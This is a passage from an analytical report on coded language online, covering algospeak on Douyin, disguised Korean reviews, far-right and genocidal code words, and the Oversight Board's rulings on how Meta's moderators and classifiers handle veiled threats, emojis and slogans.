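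In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured the practice on a much larger scale in Chinese. Zhao collected 200,913 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they are usually much more popular. The genre suits this research because films contain plenty of violence and the narrators caption what they say. A creator may say "elf" (*jingling*) aloud but replace the second of its two characters with the letter L in the caption.

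Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software and used an AI model to find Chinese characters that creators had replaced with Latin letters. Zhao then checked the model's suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary leaves out emojis, dropped words and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so it undercounts algospeak.

About 80% of the channels altered words at least occasionally, but only 15% of videos contained an altered word. Creators disguised words about killing most often, in 5.5% of cases. Across all topics, they altered about 90,000 of the roughly 3.3 million occurrences of words in the dictionary, or less than 3%. Almost all creators seem to know the custom, but a small group accounts for much of its use.

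Creators also disguised words such as "first" and "most" about 10,000 times. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin applies that rule to sellers. Film summaries aren't advertisements, but creators behave as if the rule covered them. Douyin's vice-president has said that the restriction doesn't apply to ordinary users, and that the supposed need for substitutes such as *mi* ("rice") for "money" is a rumour from unofficial guides.

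Zhao concludes that creators act on what they believe about moderation, and that they don't trust the platform enough to accept its assurances. This is plausible and fits the TikTok interviews, but Zhao didn't interview the creators or have access to Douyin's decisions. A creator who mostly trusts Douyin might still disguise a word, because changing one character takes almost no effort and losing a video can be a serious loss. Others may copy the style of the genre.

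The overall alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in videos with a paid advertisement, although Zhao had expected creators to be more careful in them because they had more to lose. The rate for the most frequently altered terms was 3.1 points lower, though Zhao's text describes that result as an increase. But the creators disguised superlatives more often, in 3.0% of cases compared with 2.2% in other videos from the same channels on the same days. They may have taken the explicit rule seriously and worried less about the rumours. This explanation is tentative because only 498 videos had such advertisements.

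Two commercial tools that creators use to check their text for sensitive words didn't explain the pattern either. Zhao restored the original wording in a sample of captions and ran it through both. They flagged only 61 of the 171 words creators had disguised, and produced about 4,000 flags for words creators had left alone.

Disguised words also spread to other platforms. A viewer in Toronto may see one on YouTube because the creator was worried about Douyin, and a YouTube moderator could easily mistake it for an attempt to evade YouTube's own rules. Zhao found almost no disguised references to the most sensitive subjects, such as Xi Jinping or gay and transgender people, and suggests that creators avoid those subjects altogether.

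### Keeping a complaint from the host

People can usually read algospeak easily, but Korean travellers have a way of writing that foreigners can't read. A Korean guest can use it to warn other Koreans about a dirty flat in Paris, and the French host can't understand the review, even with translation software.

Korean script groups letters into syllable blocks. To hide a warning from a host, a reviewer swaps plain consonants for similar tense ones and adds stray consonants at the ends of blocks, so that *gaji maseyo* ("don't go") might become *kkajji masseyop*. A Korean reader can sound out the warning, but a host who pasted it into a translator would, at least until recently, get nonsense. Won Ik Cho and Soomin Kim called such writing "Google-trickers" in a 2021 classification of deliberately noisy text. Some Chinese-language reviewers on Google Maps also disguise their complaints.

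Writers of such reviews may be trying to be polite to a host who was friendly to them, though this means the host never learns that the flat is dirty. They may also be protecting themselves, since a host who can't read a review can't argue with it or ask the website to remove it. The wording doesn't show which motive matters more. People also disguise Korean words just for play, without trying to hide the meaning. For example, they write *daengdaengi* for *meongmeongi* ("doggy") because the two look alike in Korean script.

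These motives are easier to separate by asking what the writer would lose if an outsider understood the code:

- Someone evading moderation could lose the post or the account.
- Someone being polite would be embarrassed, or would embarrass somebody else.
- Someone protecting himself could face real harm. A gay teenager whose parents read his posts might lose his home.
- Someone signalling that he belongs to a group may lose very little, because other members will still recognise him.

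A person can have several of these motives for the same post. The TikTok creators who wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian" wanted to keep their videos up and protect their ability to talk about their lives.

### Hostile codes and the people who learn them

Group belonging is most visible in studies of the far right. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe examined the comments under a single TikTok video, posted by the *Daily Mail* in January 2025. The video showed Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration, including a gesture that some viewers took for a Nazi salute, and had 131,000 comments within days.

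The researchers collected comments by hand and found several number codes. Neo-Nazis use 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. One user wrote that he had watched the video 88 times because 6 weren't enough. The researchers took the 6 as a reference to the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

Some users explained to others in the comments how to use the codes correctly. Learning what 88 means gives a newcomer something in common with the people who taught him. People who mainly wanted to hide would be unlikely to teach the codes in public, so the teaching is better evidence of recruitment or belonging than of evasion.

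People who look for hidden meanings may find ones the writer didn't intend. One comment combined the number 23 with a DNA emoji, and the researchers suggested that 23 might stand for W, the 23rd letter of the alphabet, and so for the white race. That reading may be right, but humans also have 23 pairs of chromosomes. A moderator who removed the comment based on that reading alone could be punishing somebody for a remark about biology.

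The following year, VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism, published a larger study of TikTok, *Hate in Small Portions* (2026). It opens with an Instagram video that a local politician for the far-right German party AfD had shared. The video invited viewers to wonder if "an Austrian painter" was right about elites drinking children's blood, and a juice-box emoji appeared beside the word "elite". The painter is Hitler, "juice" sounds like "Jews", and the blood recalls an old antisemitic lie. The politician said she had recognised none of this and hadn't known that Hitler painted.

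The researchers used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 German and English posts, then read a sample of 2,446. They judged about 3% to be unambiguously antisemitic and another 19% to be ambiguous, meaning that they could be read as antisemitic but also in other ways. A common ambiguous reference was the number 271, from the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust.

Ambiguous posts also reached more people. A quarter of them got more than 27,000 views, while a quarter of the explicit posts got more than about 16,500. This is rather weak evidence for the researchers' claim that ambiguity "outperforms" explicitness. The explicit group probably contained only about 70 posts, and TikTok may have removed other explicit posts before they could spread or before the researchers could collect them.

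The most prominent hashtag was #Agartha, the name of a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow Earth. Users combine it with flying saucers, SS uniforms and a brand of energy drink, generally as a joke. VOX-Pol's *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok* describes a network of more than 43,000 such videos as "awful but lawful". Few of the people who share them are likely to believe in the hollow Earth, and some probably just like the jokes, so moderators can't treat the hashtag as proof of what a user believes. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a similar YouTube video that put the slogan "Never Lose Your Smile" beside a hashtag about "the Austrian painter", meaning Hitler.

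### How slang leaves the forum

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, has tried to track such words as they spread. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) draws on about 305,000 antisemitic posts that ISD collected from more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026. ISD searched for roughly 1,000 keywords, but only 30% to 50% of the matches were relevant, so it used a language model to pick out the antisemitic posts.

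Benzoni calls the process lexical laundering. A word starts on an extremist forum, often the anonymous message board 4chan, and becomes easier to deny as it reaches bigger platforms, although insiders still know its original meaning. Four examples had got different distances:

- Compounds ending in a homophobic slur have barely left 4chan, which had nearly three-quarters of their uses. Nobody could pass them off as harmless.
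- "Gorillion", an invented number that mocks the Holocaust's death toll, was in steady use on forums for years. Its use on X then rose sharply in October 2023, at the start of the war in Gaza.
- "Goyslop" combines "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, with "slop". It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jews feed other people unhealthy food, but wellness influencers now apply it to junk food in general.
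- The ending "-maxxing", meaning to improve something as far as possible, came from misogynistic forums. It is now everyday slang, and antisemites have begun to build their own words with it.

A candidate for governor of Florida called school meals "goyslop" at a campaign event. He first said he didn't know what the word meant, and later said he had used it because it was funny. Some people clearly use the word without knowing where it came from, which protects those who do know.

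The monthly figures show "goyslop" on forums long before it surged on X, which fits Benzoni's account. But they don't show that the same people brought it to X, and a word's use can also rise because of a war or one popular influencer.

4chan supplied about a quarter of the posts. He estimates its real share at nearer 60%, because ISD kept only a fifth of the material it collected there. Multiplying 4chan's posts by five does give roughly 60%, but ISD cut several other large sources in the same way, and 4chan's share is lower if their posts are multiplied too.

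### Coded words in Rwanda and Kenya

Most monitoring concerns Europe and North America, but coded words have accompanied much worse violence elsewhere. In Rwanda, Hutu extremists, encouraged by the radio station RTLM, led the murder of at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, between April and July 1994. RTLM's presenters spoke of *inyenzi* ("cockroaches"), a name from the 1960s for Tutsi rebels who attacked at night, and *inkotanyi*, the name of the rebel force then fighting the government. A presenter who called for vigilance against *inkotanyi* could say he meant enemy soldiers, but many listeners understood him to mean every Tutsi. Officials and militiamen also told people to "work" (*gukora*) when they meant kill.

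A foreigner relying on a dictionary would have missed much of this. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda relied on a linguist, Mathias Ruzindana, to explain such terms in the trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor whom it convicted of genocide in 1998. The judges held that incitement can be direct even when it is implicit, because the test is what the audience immediately understands in its own language and culture. This test is much closer to how Grice's listener infers meaning than to how a blocklist matches words.

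Researchers disagree about how much RTLM mattered. The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that its effect was smaller than people assume and that local leaders persuaded most killers face to face. In 2014 the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that received its signal with villages where hills blocked it, and attributed about a tenth of the participation in the killings to its broadcasts. Neither study separates the coded words from RTLM's open calls for violence, so it is hard to say how much the code contributed.

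In Kenya, more than 1,100 people died in violence after the election of December 2007. In the Rift Valley, people used *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", to refer to people from other ethnic groups, whom they wanted to remove like stains. In January 2022, police arrested a senator, Mithika Linturi, after he urged a rally to get rid of the *madoadoa*. He apologised and said that people had misunderstood him. Later, before that year's election, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a government body, published *Hatelex*, a list of hate terms in several languages that included *madoadoa*.

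An official list helps moderators abroad notice words they would otherwise miss, and makes it harder for politicians to claim ignorance. But listed words can also have harmless uses. *Madoadoa*, for example, is the ordinary word for a leopard's spots. The list also included *hatupangwingwi*, a slang phrase from a pop song meaning roughly "nobody tells us what to do", which had become a slogan of William Ruto's presidential campaign. The High Court suspended the ban on that phrase. When a government body decides which words are hateful during an election, its opponents have reason to worry that their own slogans will be listed.

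### Why codes change

UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, has studied the coded words people use to deny the Holocaust. In *Coded language and memes* (2025), an article by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, UNESCO explained that moderators struggle to keep up because the vocabulary and the ideology behind it keep changing.

Coded words and euphemisms can stop working for three reasons. First, filters may begin to detect them. Several of the interviewed TikTok creators believed that the software had come to recognize "seggs", so they switched to other words, emojis and gestures. Second, outsiders can adopt a code until using it no longer marks someone as an insider. Benzoni quotes a user complaining that "goyslop" had become so popular that it had lost its meaning. Third, even a polite word can take on the associations of the thing it refers to. "Toilet" was once a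 delicate word for a dressing table, but it lost its delicacy as people used it for the lavatory, and Americans now prefer "restroom". Steven Pinker named this process the euphemism treadmill.

Codes change at different speeds depending on why people use them. A creator evading a filter has to find a new word once the filter blocks the old one. A neo-Nazi can keep using 88 even though anyone can look it up, because his friends still recognise it and he can still claim it's his birth year. A blocklist may therefore stay useful for old group symbols like 88 for years but become outdated for algospeak within months.

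This turnover is hard to measure because researchers usually search for terms they already know. If posts containing "seggs" fall by half, users may have stopped talking about sex or switched to a word that nobody has listed yet. For the same reason, keyword searches can't show how common coded speech is. VOX-Pol acknowledges that hashtags capture only what authors chose to tag, and says its figures don't estimate how much antisemitism is on TikTok.

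Lists of known terms also over-represent codes that outsiders have already worked out, so studies based on them probably make coded speech look easier to spot than it is. Firoozfar and colleagues partly avoided this by adding randomly chosen posts to those they found through known terms. But two annotators still had to recognise each code, and they would have marked a dog whistle that neither knew as an ordinary sentence.

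## Platform rulings on coded threats, slurs and figures of speech

Outsiders rarely learn why a moderator misread a post. The Oversight Board's rulings are an exception because the Board questions Meta about individual posts and publishes much of what it learns. Meta funds the Board through a trust and must follow its rulings on those posts. It must also respond to the Board's wider recommendations, but can reject them.

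The Board takes very few of the appeals it receives and looks for cases that are difficult or point to a wider problem. Meta lost nearly all of the cases below, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often its moderators are wrong. The cases are useful as evidence of how mistakes happen.

### Monkey emojis in Brazil and Ireland

In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a clip from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the clip labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The same month, an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video condemning teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. A commenter wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to having fun with all the monkeys out in the street. The comment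 used emojis in place of the word "monkeys".

Meta's public rules forbid comparing Black people to apes, and its guidance for reviewers lists the monkey emoji as one that people can use to make the comparison. Although Meta already knew this code, both posts stayed up until the Board chose the cases, when Meta changed its mind and removed them.

According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta's classifier flagged both posts as possible violations. It then classified the Brazilian clip as harmless, and took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language as English. Twelve people reported the clip and 62 reported the comment, but Meta prioritized neither for human review. A fault in Meta's tools also kept the Brazilian post from being translated properly and sent it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. When users appealed,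 human reviewers kept both posts up.

Meta says it has fixed the routing fault, and a language detector that fails on English is presumably fixable too. The reviewers' mistakes on appeal are more worrying, because the written instructions were adequate and the reviewers didn't follow them. Meta tells reviewers to consider the whole post and whatever it replies to, and the Irish comment is hard to misread under a video about racist abuse. Meta attributed the errors partly to incomplete review and misapplied guidance on emojis.

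Meta also told the Board that its classifiers prioritise removing explicit hateful conduct to avoid wrongful removals. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on each of Facebook and Instagram over a year, and most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some people used the emoji as an insult, some to condemn racism, and some, who appeared to be Black themselves, as a joke. A classifier that removed posts for the emoji alone would therefore wrongly remove many of them. But concentrating on explicit abuse makes it easier to evade removal by replacing words with emojis, which are common in racist abuse. In a 2020 study of abuse sent to players, the English footballers' union and a data company found emojis in 29% of the racist tweets they identified.

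User reports are supposed to catch what classifiers miss, and Meta has relied on them more since 7 January 2025. Before then, its software searched for and removed hateful conduct without waiting for a complaint. The software can still detect such posts, but Meta now generally removes them only after a user reports them or a Trusted Partner escalates them. Trusted Partners are NGOs, aid agencies and researchers who alert Meta to emerging risks. Meta makes exceptions, for example in countries in crisis.

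Reports are little help when a user shares a dog whistle in a group that agrees with him, because nobody there has a reason to complain. In the two emoji cases, 74 people did complain, but their reports made no difference.

### A portrait covered in blood

In July 2024, an influential member of La Resistencia, a loose group of right-wing activists in Peru, posted a portrait of the well-known leader of a human rights organisation. Somebody had altered it, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. In the caption, the activist hinted at financial wrongdoing by NGOs and accused them of encouraging violent protests.

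One reviewer found no violation, and Meta closed an appeal automatically. A Trusted Partner then warned that the post could contribute to imminent violence. Meta disabled the account, but only because the user had several accounts under similar names. When the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed the post again and still found no violation.

The case turned on Meta's test for veiled threats, which the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) explains. Meta removes a coded statement as a threat only if it finds both of these:

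- **A threat signal.** For example, the author is retaliating for something, or the statement works as a threatening call to action.
- **A context signal.** For example, local experts confirm that the statement could lead to imminent violence, or the target reports it.

The stranger's comment about old wooden buildings would probably meet the test for a threat, because he was retaliating against the shop owner for talking to the police and she reported him herself. But Meta applies the test only to escalated content. Ordinary reviewers aren't told to look for such threats, and the Board found that the reviewer in Peru couldn't have sent the post to the specialists who do. The shop owner's complaint would have to reach them another way, such as through a Trusted Partner or press coverage, and few shopkeepers have access to either.

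Meta's reply, *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), defended this arrangement. A reviewer can recognise a direct threat from a few clear signs, such as a target and a method. But if a user writes that somebody will pay for what they did and that he knows where to find them, specialists have to ask colleagues and outside contacts about both people. This is a good argument for letting specialists make the final decision, since thousands of reviewers applying a vague rule would probably remove a lot of harmless anger, but it is a weaker argument for giving those reviewers no way to forward a post that worries them.

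Specialist review doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Meta argued that the picture most obviously meant the woman had "blood on her hands", which would make it political criticism. It pointed to her slight smile and the lack of visible cuts, and said stab wounds might have changed its view. The Board replied that her hands weren't in the picture, that she was smiling because somebody had altered a professional headshot, and that the blood ran down from one side of her head as it would from a wound.

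The Board explains this picture better than Meta does. Meta's reading isn't absurd, because protesters do splash red paint on portraits of politicians they accuse of killing people. But the Board also pointed out that Meta had used the caption to interpret the image and not vice versa. Together, the caption and image express a grievance and show what might happen to the person blamed for it.

The strongest evidence came from outside the post. Research for the Board found that the post's author had helped organise gatherings that targeted journalists and human rights defenders with death threats. The United Nations had also documented attacks by La Resistencia on groups that La Resistencia had accused in similar terms. Neither a classifier nor an ordinary reviewer would normally have this information. The whole Board agreed that the post was a veiled threat. Some members thought it also broke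 the ordinary rule against threats, which the first reviewer could have applied.

The Board asked how many posts Meta checks for veiled threats, and Meta said it doesn't keep count. Without that figure, the Board couldn't estimate how many such threats Meta misses.

The test can also lead to wrongful removals. In the 2022 drill case, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a clip of a rap song, and Meta's specialists removed it as a veiled threat because it referred to an earlier shooting. The Board found too little evidence of a credible threat and overturned the removal. The police may well know more about local gangs than Meta does, but when they supply the context signal, their suspicions of a whole genre can also influence the decision.

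### "Drop dead" and "death to"

In January 2024 a Threads user replied to a post about a funding scandal in the party of Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida. The reply called for an explanation in parliament, added the equivalent of "hah", and ended with hashtags such as "die, tax-evasion glasses". The Japanese word translated as "die" was *shine* (pronounced "shee-neh"), which roughly means "drop dead".

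One person reported the reply. Threads used only human reviewers for reports at the time, and because of a backlog, the first reviewer saw the reply about three weeks later. That reviewer removed it as a threat, and another upheld the removal on appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024), both reviewers spoke Japanese and knew the political background. Linguists told the Board that people mostly use *shine* to express anger or contempt. Meta restored the reply after the Board chose the case.

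The rule explains the mistake better than any lack of knowledge. Meta's internal guidelines required reviewers to remove calls for death that used the phrase "death to" when the target was a "high-risk person", which includes heads of state. Reviewers had no authority to consider whether the writer meant it. Meta acknowledged that "die" and "death to" can be hard to separate in translation. It said its specialists would have left the reply up under either translation, since a demand for answers in parliament suggests political criticism.

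Meta had reason to be careful because a gunman had killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 and a man had thrown a pipe bomb at a Kishida event in 2023. But experts told the Board they saw no clear link between online threats and these attacks. The user had fewer than 1,000 followers, and nobody had liked the reply.

The Board recommended that ordinary reviewers take local language and context into account when they enforce the "death to" rule. It considered and rejected letting only specialists enforce the rule, because Meta has far fewer specialists than ordinary reviewers and they see only what reaches them through certain channels, so real death threats would have stayed up. This fits its criticism of the veiled-threat rule in Peru, where it thought Meta reserved too much for specialists. Giving ordinary reviewers more discretion would probably also lead them to disagree more often,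 an effect that the Board's rulings don't measure.

The Board's Japanese announcement of the case replaced *shine* with *kutabare*, and the Board had to publish a correction. Both words roughly mean "drop dead," but swapping them could change the outcome under a rule that depends on exact wording.

The Persian phrase *marg bar* literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters have long used it to mean "down with". In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose beard formed a fist holding a chained woman. The caption said *marg bar* to him and to his "anti-women" government. Another user reported the post, and a moderator removed it as a threat and put a strike on the author's account. Meta restricted the author's ability to post for seven days and to take part in groups for 30. This was shortly before an official day celebrating the compulsory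 hijab, when critics of the government hold protests. Meta then closed the author's appeal automatically.

After the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta restored the cartoon under its newsworthiness exception but still considered it a violation. Meta had used the exception only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022, so it could hardly have covered everyone who used the slogan. The Board ruled in January 2023 that the post needed no exception because it contained no threat.

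The Board also concluded that no universal rule on "death to" could work. It contrasted *marg bar Khamenei* with *marg bar Salman Rushdie*. Khamenei's predecessor had called for the novelist's death, and an attacker nearly killed him in 2022. The slogans differ only in the name, but the first protests against a ruler and the second could help get a man killed. A rule based on wording therefore fails even within Persian, let alone across languages.

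Meta agreed to tell its reviewers that the Khamenei slogan was acceptable in the context of protests in Iran. The Board later counted posts to see whether this had helped. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) reports about 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after the ruling and no statistically significant change on Facebook. The Instagram increase is encouraging, but it could reflect fewer removals, more people using the slogan, or both. Protests had spread across Iran in the autumn of 2022, after the cartoon appeared and before the Board ruled, so use of the slogan was not steady.

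### A Burmese word for a state and its people

In April 2021, two months after the army seized power in Myanmar, a Facebook user there wrote about how to cut off the army's funding. In one sentence, the user swore at the *ta-yote* over China's treatment of Hong Kong. *Ta-yote* can mean either China or the Chinese people. Facebook translated the word as "the Chinese" and removed the post as hate speech. About half a million people had seen the post, and none had reported it.

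According to the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot* (2021), the removal began when Facebook randomly picked a copy of the post to help train a classifier. A reviewer marked the copy as a violation, and an automated account then found the original and sent it for review. Two more reviewers agreed to remove it, and a fourth rejected the user's appeal. All four belonged to Facebook's Burmese team.

The reviewers were following an unpublished Facebook default. Unless the author made clear that only the country was meant, they had to treat swearing about a nationality as aimed at the people too. This has little effect on careful writers in English, who can choose between "China" and "the Chinese". Burmese has one word for both, so the same default affects many more innocent posts. The Board's two translators had no doubt that this author meant the state, because the sentence was about its financial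 policies and the post used terms that the two governments use for each other.

Facebook had some grounds for caution, given reports of rising hostility to Chinese people in Myanmar and of injuries and deaths in a suspected arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory. Even so, the Board thought the default could shield a government from criticism. It asked Facebook to provide its internal guidance in the languages its reviewers work in.

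The reviewers in the Japanese and Burmese cases all knew the language, so adding native speakers would have helped only if the rules had let them use that knowledge. Facebook had used the Burmese post as an example of hate speech to train its classifier, and the Board told it to correct the label. In the Japanese case, the Board warned that software trained on decisions made under a rigid rule is likely to repeat them on a larger scale.

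### "From the river to the sea"

The Board was divided over the slogan "From the river to the sea", which refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, including Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Many people who chant it are calling for Palestinian freedom and equal rights, but some mean it as a call to destroy Israel, and others hear it that way. The phrase appears in the 2017 charter of Hamas, which attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

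In September 2024, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on three Facebook posts from November 2023 that used the slogan "From the river to the sea". One was a comment that included the slogan as a hashtag, another was an image of watermelon slices that spelled it out, and the third was a statement by a Canadian community organisation. The image had about 8 million views, and more than 900 users had reported it. Meta had left all three posts up, and the Board agreed with that decision.

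The majority held that the phrase has several meanings and can't by itself count as hate speech, incitement or praise of Hamas. None of the three posts called for violence or mentioned Hamas, and a general ban would have removed a lot of legitimate political speech. A minority thought that Meta should now presume the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly indicates otherwise, because of its place in the Hamas charter and the October attack.

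The majority and the minority would both remove the slogan when it appears beside praise for the attack, and keep it when it appears beside a plea for equal rights for Jews and Palestinians. Their disagreement matters most for posts with little or no context, such as a bare hashtag. The majority's approach lets a person who means the slogan as a call for killing post it freely if he adds nothing else, while the minority's requires someone who means it peacefully to explain herself or have the post removed. The majority has the stronger case, because the minority's approach would presume guilt in a very large number of people, as happened with the Burmese word. That judgement depends on peaceful uses being common, which researchers can study.

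They have had more trouble doing so since August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool the Board had used to count the *marg bar* posts. In the same ruling, the Board asked Meta to give CrowdTangle's former users quick access to its replacement, and to provide a full list of those users so the Board could check. Meta reported in March 2026 that this recommendation was complete, although it has refused to provide the list for privacy reasons.

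Meta used to treat the Arabic word *shaheed* as praise whenever it referred to somebody on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The word, usually translated as "martyr", is a term of respect for some of the dead, including people killed in accidents or wars. After Meta's Oversight Board objected in 2024, Meta told its reviewers to allow the word in social and political discussion. Elsewhere, reviewers are to remove posts that use the word and also contain a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

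Older Poles often learned *murzyn* as a neutral word for a Black person, but many Black Poles find it insulting. The Oversight Board asked Meta to add the word to its list of slurs for Poland. Meta instead decided to treat it as a "proxy term", another name for a protected group. An attack on *murzyni* now counts as an attack on Black people, but the word alone doesn't break the rules. This protects people who discuss the word or use it in the older sense, but it also leaves up some uses that are meant to wound.

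### A second opinion in one direction

During the emoji cases, Meta told the Board that after January 2025 it had begun using large language models more widely as an extra check on enforcement decisions, mainly for content that its existing systems had already flagged for removal. A model that reviews only flagged content can help keep innocent posts from being removed, but it can't catch harmful posts that the earlier checks missed.

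A language model that checks only the posts an existing system has flagged can raise precision but not recall. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts contain coded abuse, and the system flags 70 posts for removal, of which 30 are abusive and 40 are innocent. Its precision is 30/70, or 43%, and its recall is 30%. If the model clears only the 40 innocent posts, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 30% because the model doesn't check the 70 abusive posts that the system missed. If it also clears three abusive posts by mistake, recall falls to 27%.

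This would not have helped with the emoji posts or the Peruvian portrait, because no system or reviewer had flagged them for removal. It could save posts like the Japanese, Persian and Burmese ones if the model had better instructions than the reviewers did. A model that applied the "death to" rule would have made the same decisions as the reviewers.

The arrangement makes sense as a way to reduce wrongful removals, which was Meta's stated aim in January 2025. It is also cheaper than running a large model on every post. Meta could keep most of that saving and still catch some missed abuse by getting a second opinion on posts that the first system clears but many users report. The Irish comment drew 62 reports, so it would easily have qualified for one.

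Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes plans for more advanced systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The company says these systems can follow regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. If these language-model tools search for violations themselves, the limit on recall no longer applies, and recall depends on how well they detect coded speech.

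There is some evidence that Meta has started to use the models this way. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the company credited them with closing gaps in its enforcement against adult nudity on Facebook. The estimated prevalence of such content fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta has given no comparable result for hateful conduct, and nudity is usually much easier to recognise than a dog whistle.

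Most of the other figures Meta highlights concern wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75% since it began its effort to reduce over-enforcement. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. That content amounts to hundreds of billions of posts, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is easier to interpret. It averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven was wrong. A platform can also reduce wrongful removals by removing less, so none of these figures shows whether its moderators or models understand coded speech better.

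Prevalence is meant to measure the harm that remains, but it depends on people or software recognising violations in a sample of posts. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase in late 2025 because better reviewer training had changed how samples were labelled. If training can change the count for nudity, the count for veiled threats must be even less certain. A reviewer who mistakes the bloodied portrait for political criticism would record it as harmless, making the prevalence estimate too low.

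### What Meta did with the recommendations

Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Much of the work on implied meaning is still at the exploration stage. The table shows the status Meta reported in March 2026.

| What the Board asked for | Year | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| Explain publicly when "death to" slogans are allowed | 2023 | Still assessing; next update due in early 2027 |
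| Stop presuming that *shaheed* is praise | 2024 | Changed for reviewers; public rules not yet updated |
| Define "high-risk persons" publicly | 2024 | Accepted in part; not yet done |
| Let ordinary reviewers allow casual, non-serious uses of "death to" | 2024 | Still assessing |
| State that images can be veiled threats | 2025 | Still assessing |
| Add *murzyn* to the Polish slur list | 2025 | Made it a proxy term instead |

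Meta has also been slow to resolve the ambiguity behind the Burmese case. The Board later asked it to distinguish between accusing a nationality of crimes and accusing the state or army of the same name. Meta has put off its next update on that request until early 2027 as well.

The Board wanted an annual check on how accurately Meta handles veiled threats, covering both missed threats and wrongly removed political speech. Meta replied in July 2025 that accuracy is hard to assess because each decision depends on local circumstances, but that it would examine samples of escalated posts. Those samples could reveal specialists' mistakes but would miss every threat that ordinary reviewers had no way to escalate. The Board suspected that these unescalated threats were the larger problem.

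The Board also called on Meta to assess how the January 2025 changes as a whole affect human rights, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reported that April. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand, and nearly a year later it was still considering what more to do.

Meta answered the emoji recommendations in April 2026, in an update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). It accepted in full the request to audit its training data for hateful uses of emojis, and said that the data already included such examples and was generally updated every day. The Board had asked for detailed results of the first audit, but Meta promised only to consider how to share "relevant insights" in confidence. Meta also said that it continuously monitors the precision of its hateful-conduct classifiers, but precision doesn't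 measure how many hateful uses of a monkey emoji a classifier misses. The classifiers will also learn from posts on which Meta's newer AI has taken action, according to the update. Unless people check those examples, the classifiers could learn from the AI's wrongful removals, as happened with the Burmese reviewers' mistake in 2021.

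## Interviews, surveys and labelling studies of human moderation

The Oversight Board gets much of its information about moderators from Meta. Researchers have interviewed moderators and users directly, or asked many people to judge the same posts and looked at where they disagreed.

### Moderators who don't know the dialect

In June 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), which compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil, and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in the Andes. Each has at least ten million speakers but is low-resource, meaning that there is little text or labelled data for building AI systems. Over 18 months the researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators and platform staff, held roundtables with 39 language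 technology specialists, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

The studies found that companies tend to assume that anyone who speaks a language can moderate any post in it. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge a post from the Gulf in a dialect she knew less well. Outsourcing firms preferred to hire locally to avoid visa problems, so Kenyans reviewed most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Some moderators in the Tamil study read posts machine-translated into English without being told the original language.

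The moderators also described reviewing 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Some mistakes that look like cultural ignorance may therefore be due to haste. Their training lasted about two weeks and relied on Western examples, such as posts from American celebrities' pages.

Rules can also lose meaning in translation. Former Quechua moderators worked from policies translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some abusive Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent and broke no clear rule, so they stayed up. Some users took advantage of this by posting in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish, but Quechua speakers also reported more harassment when they used the language.

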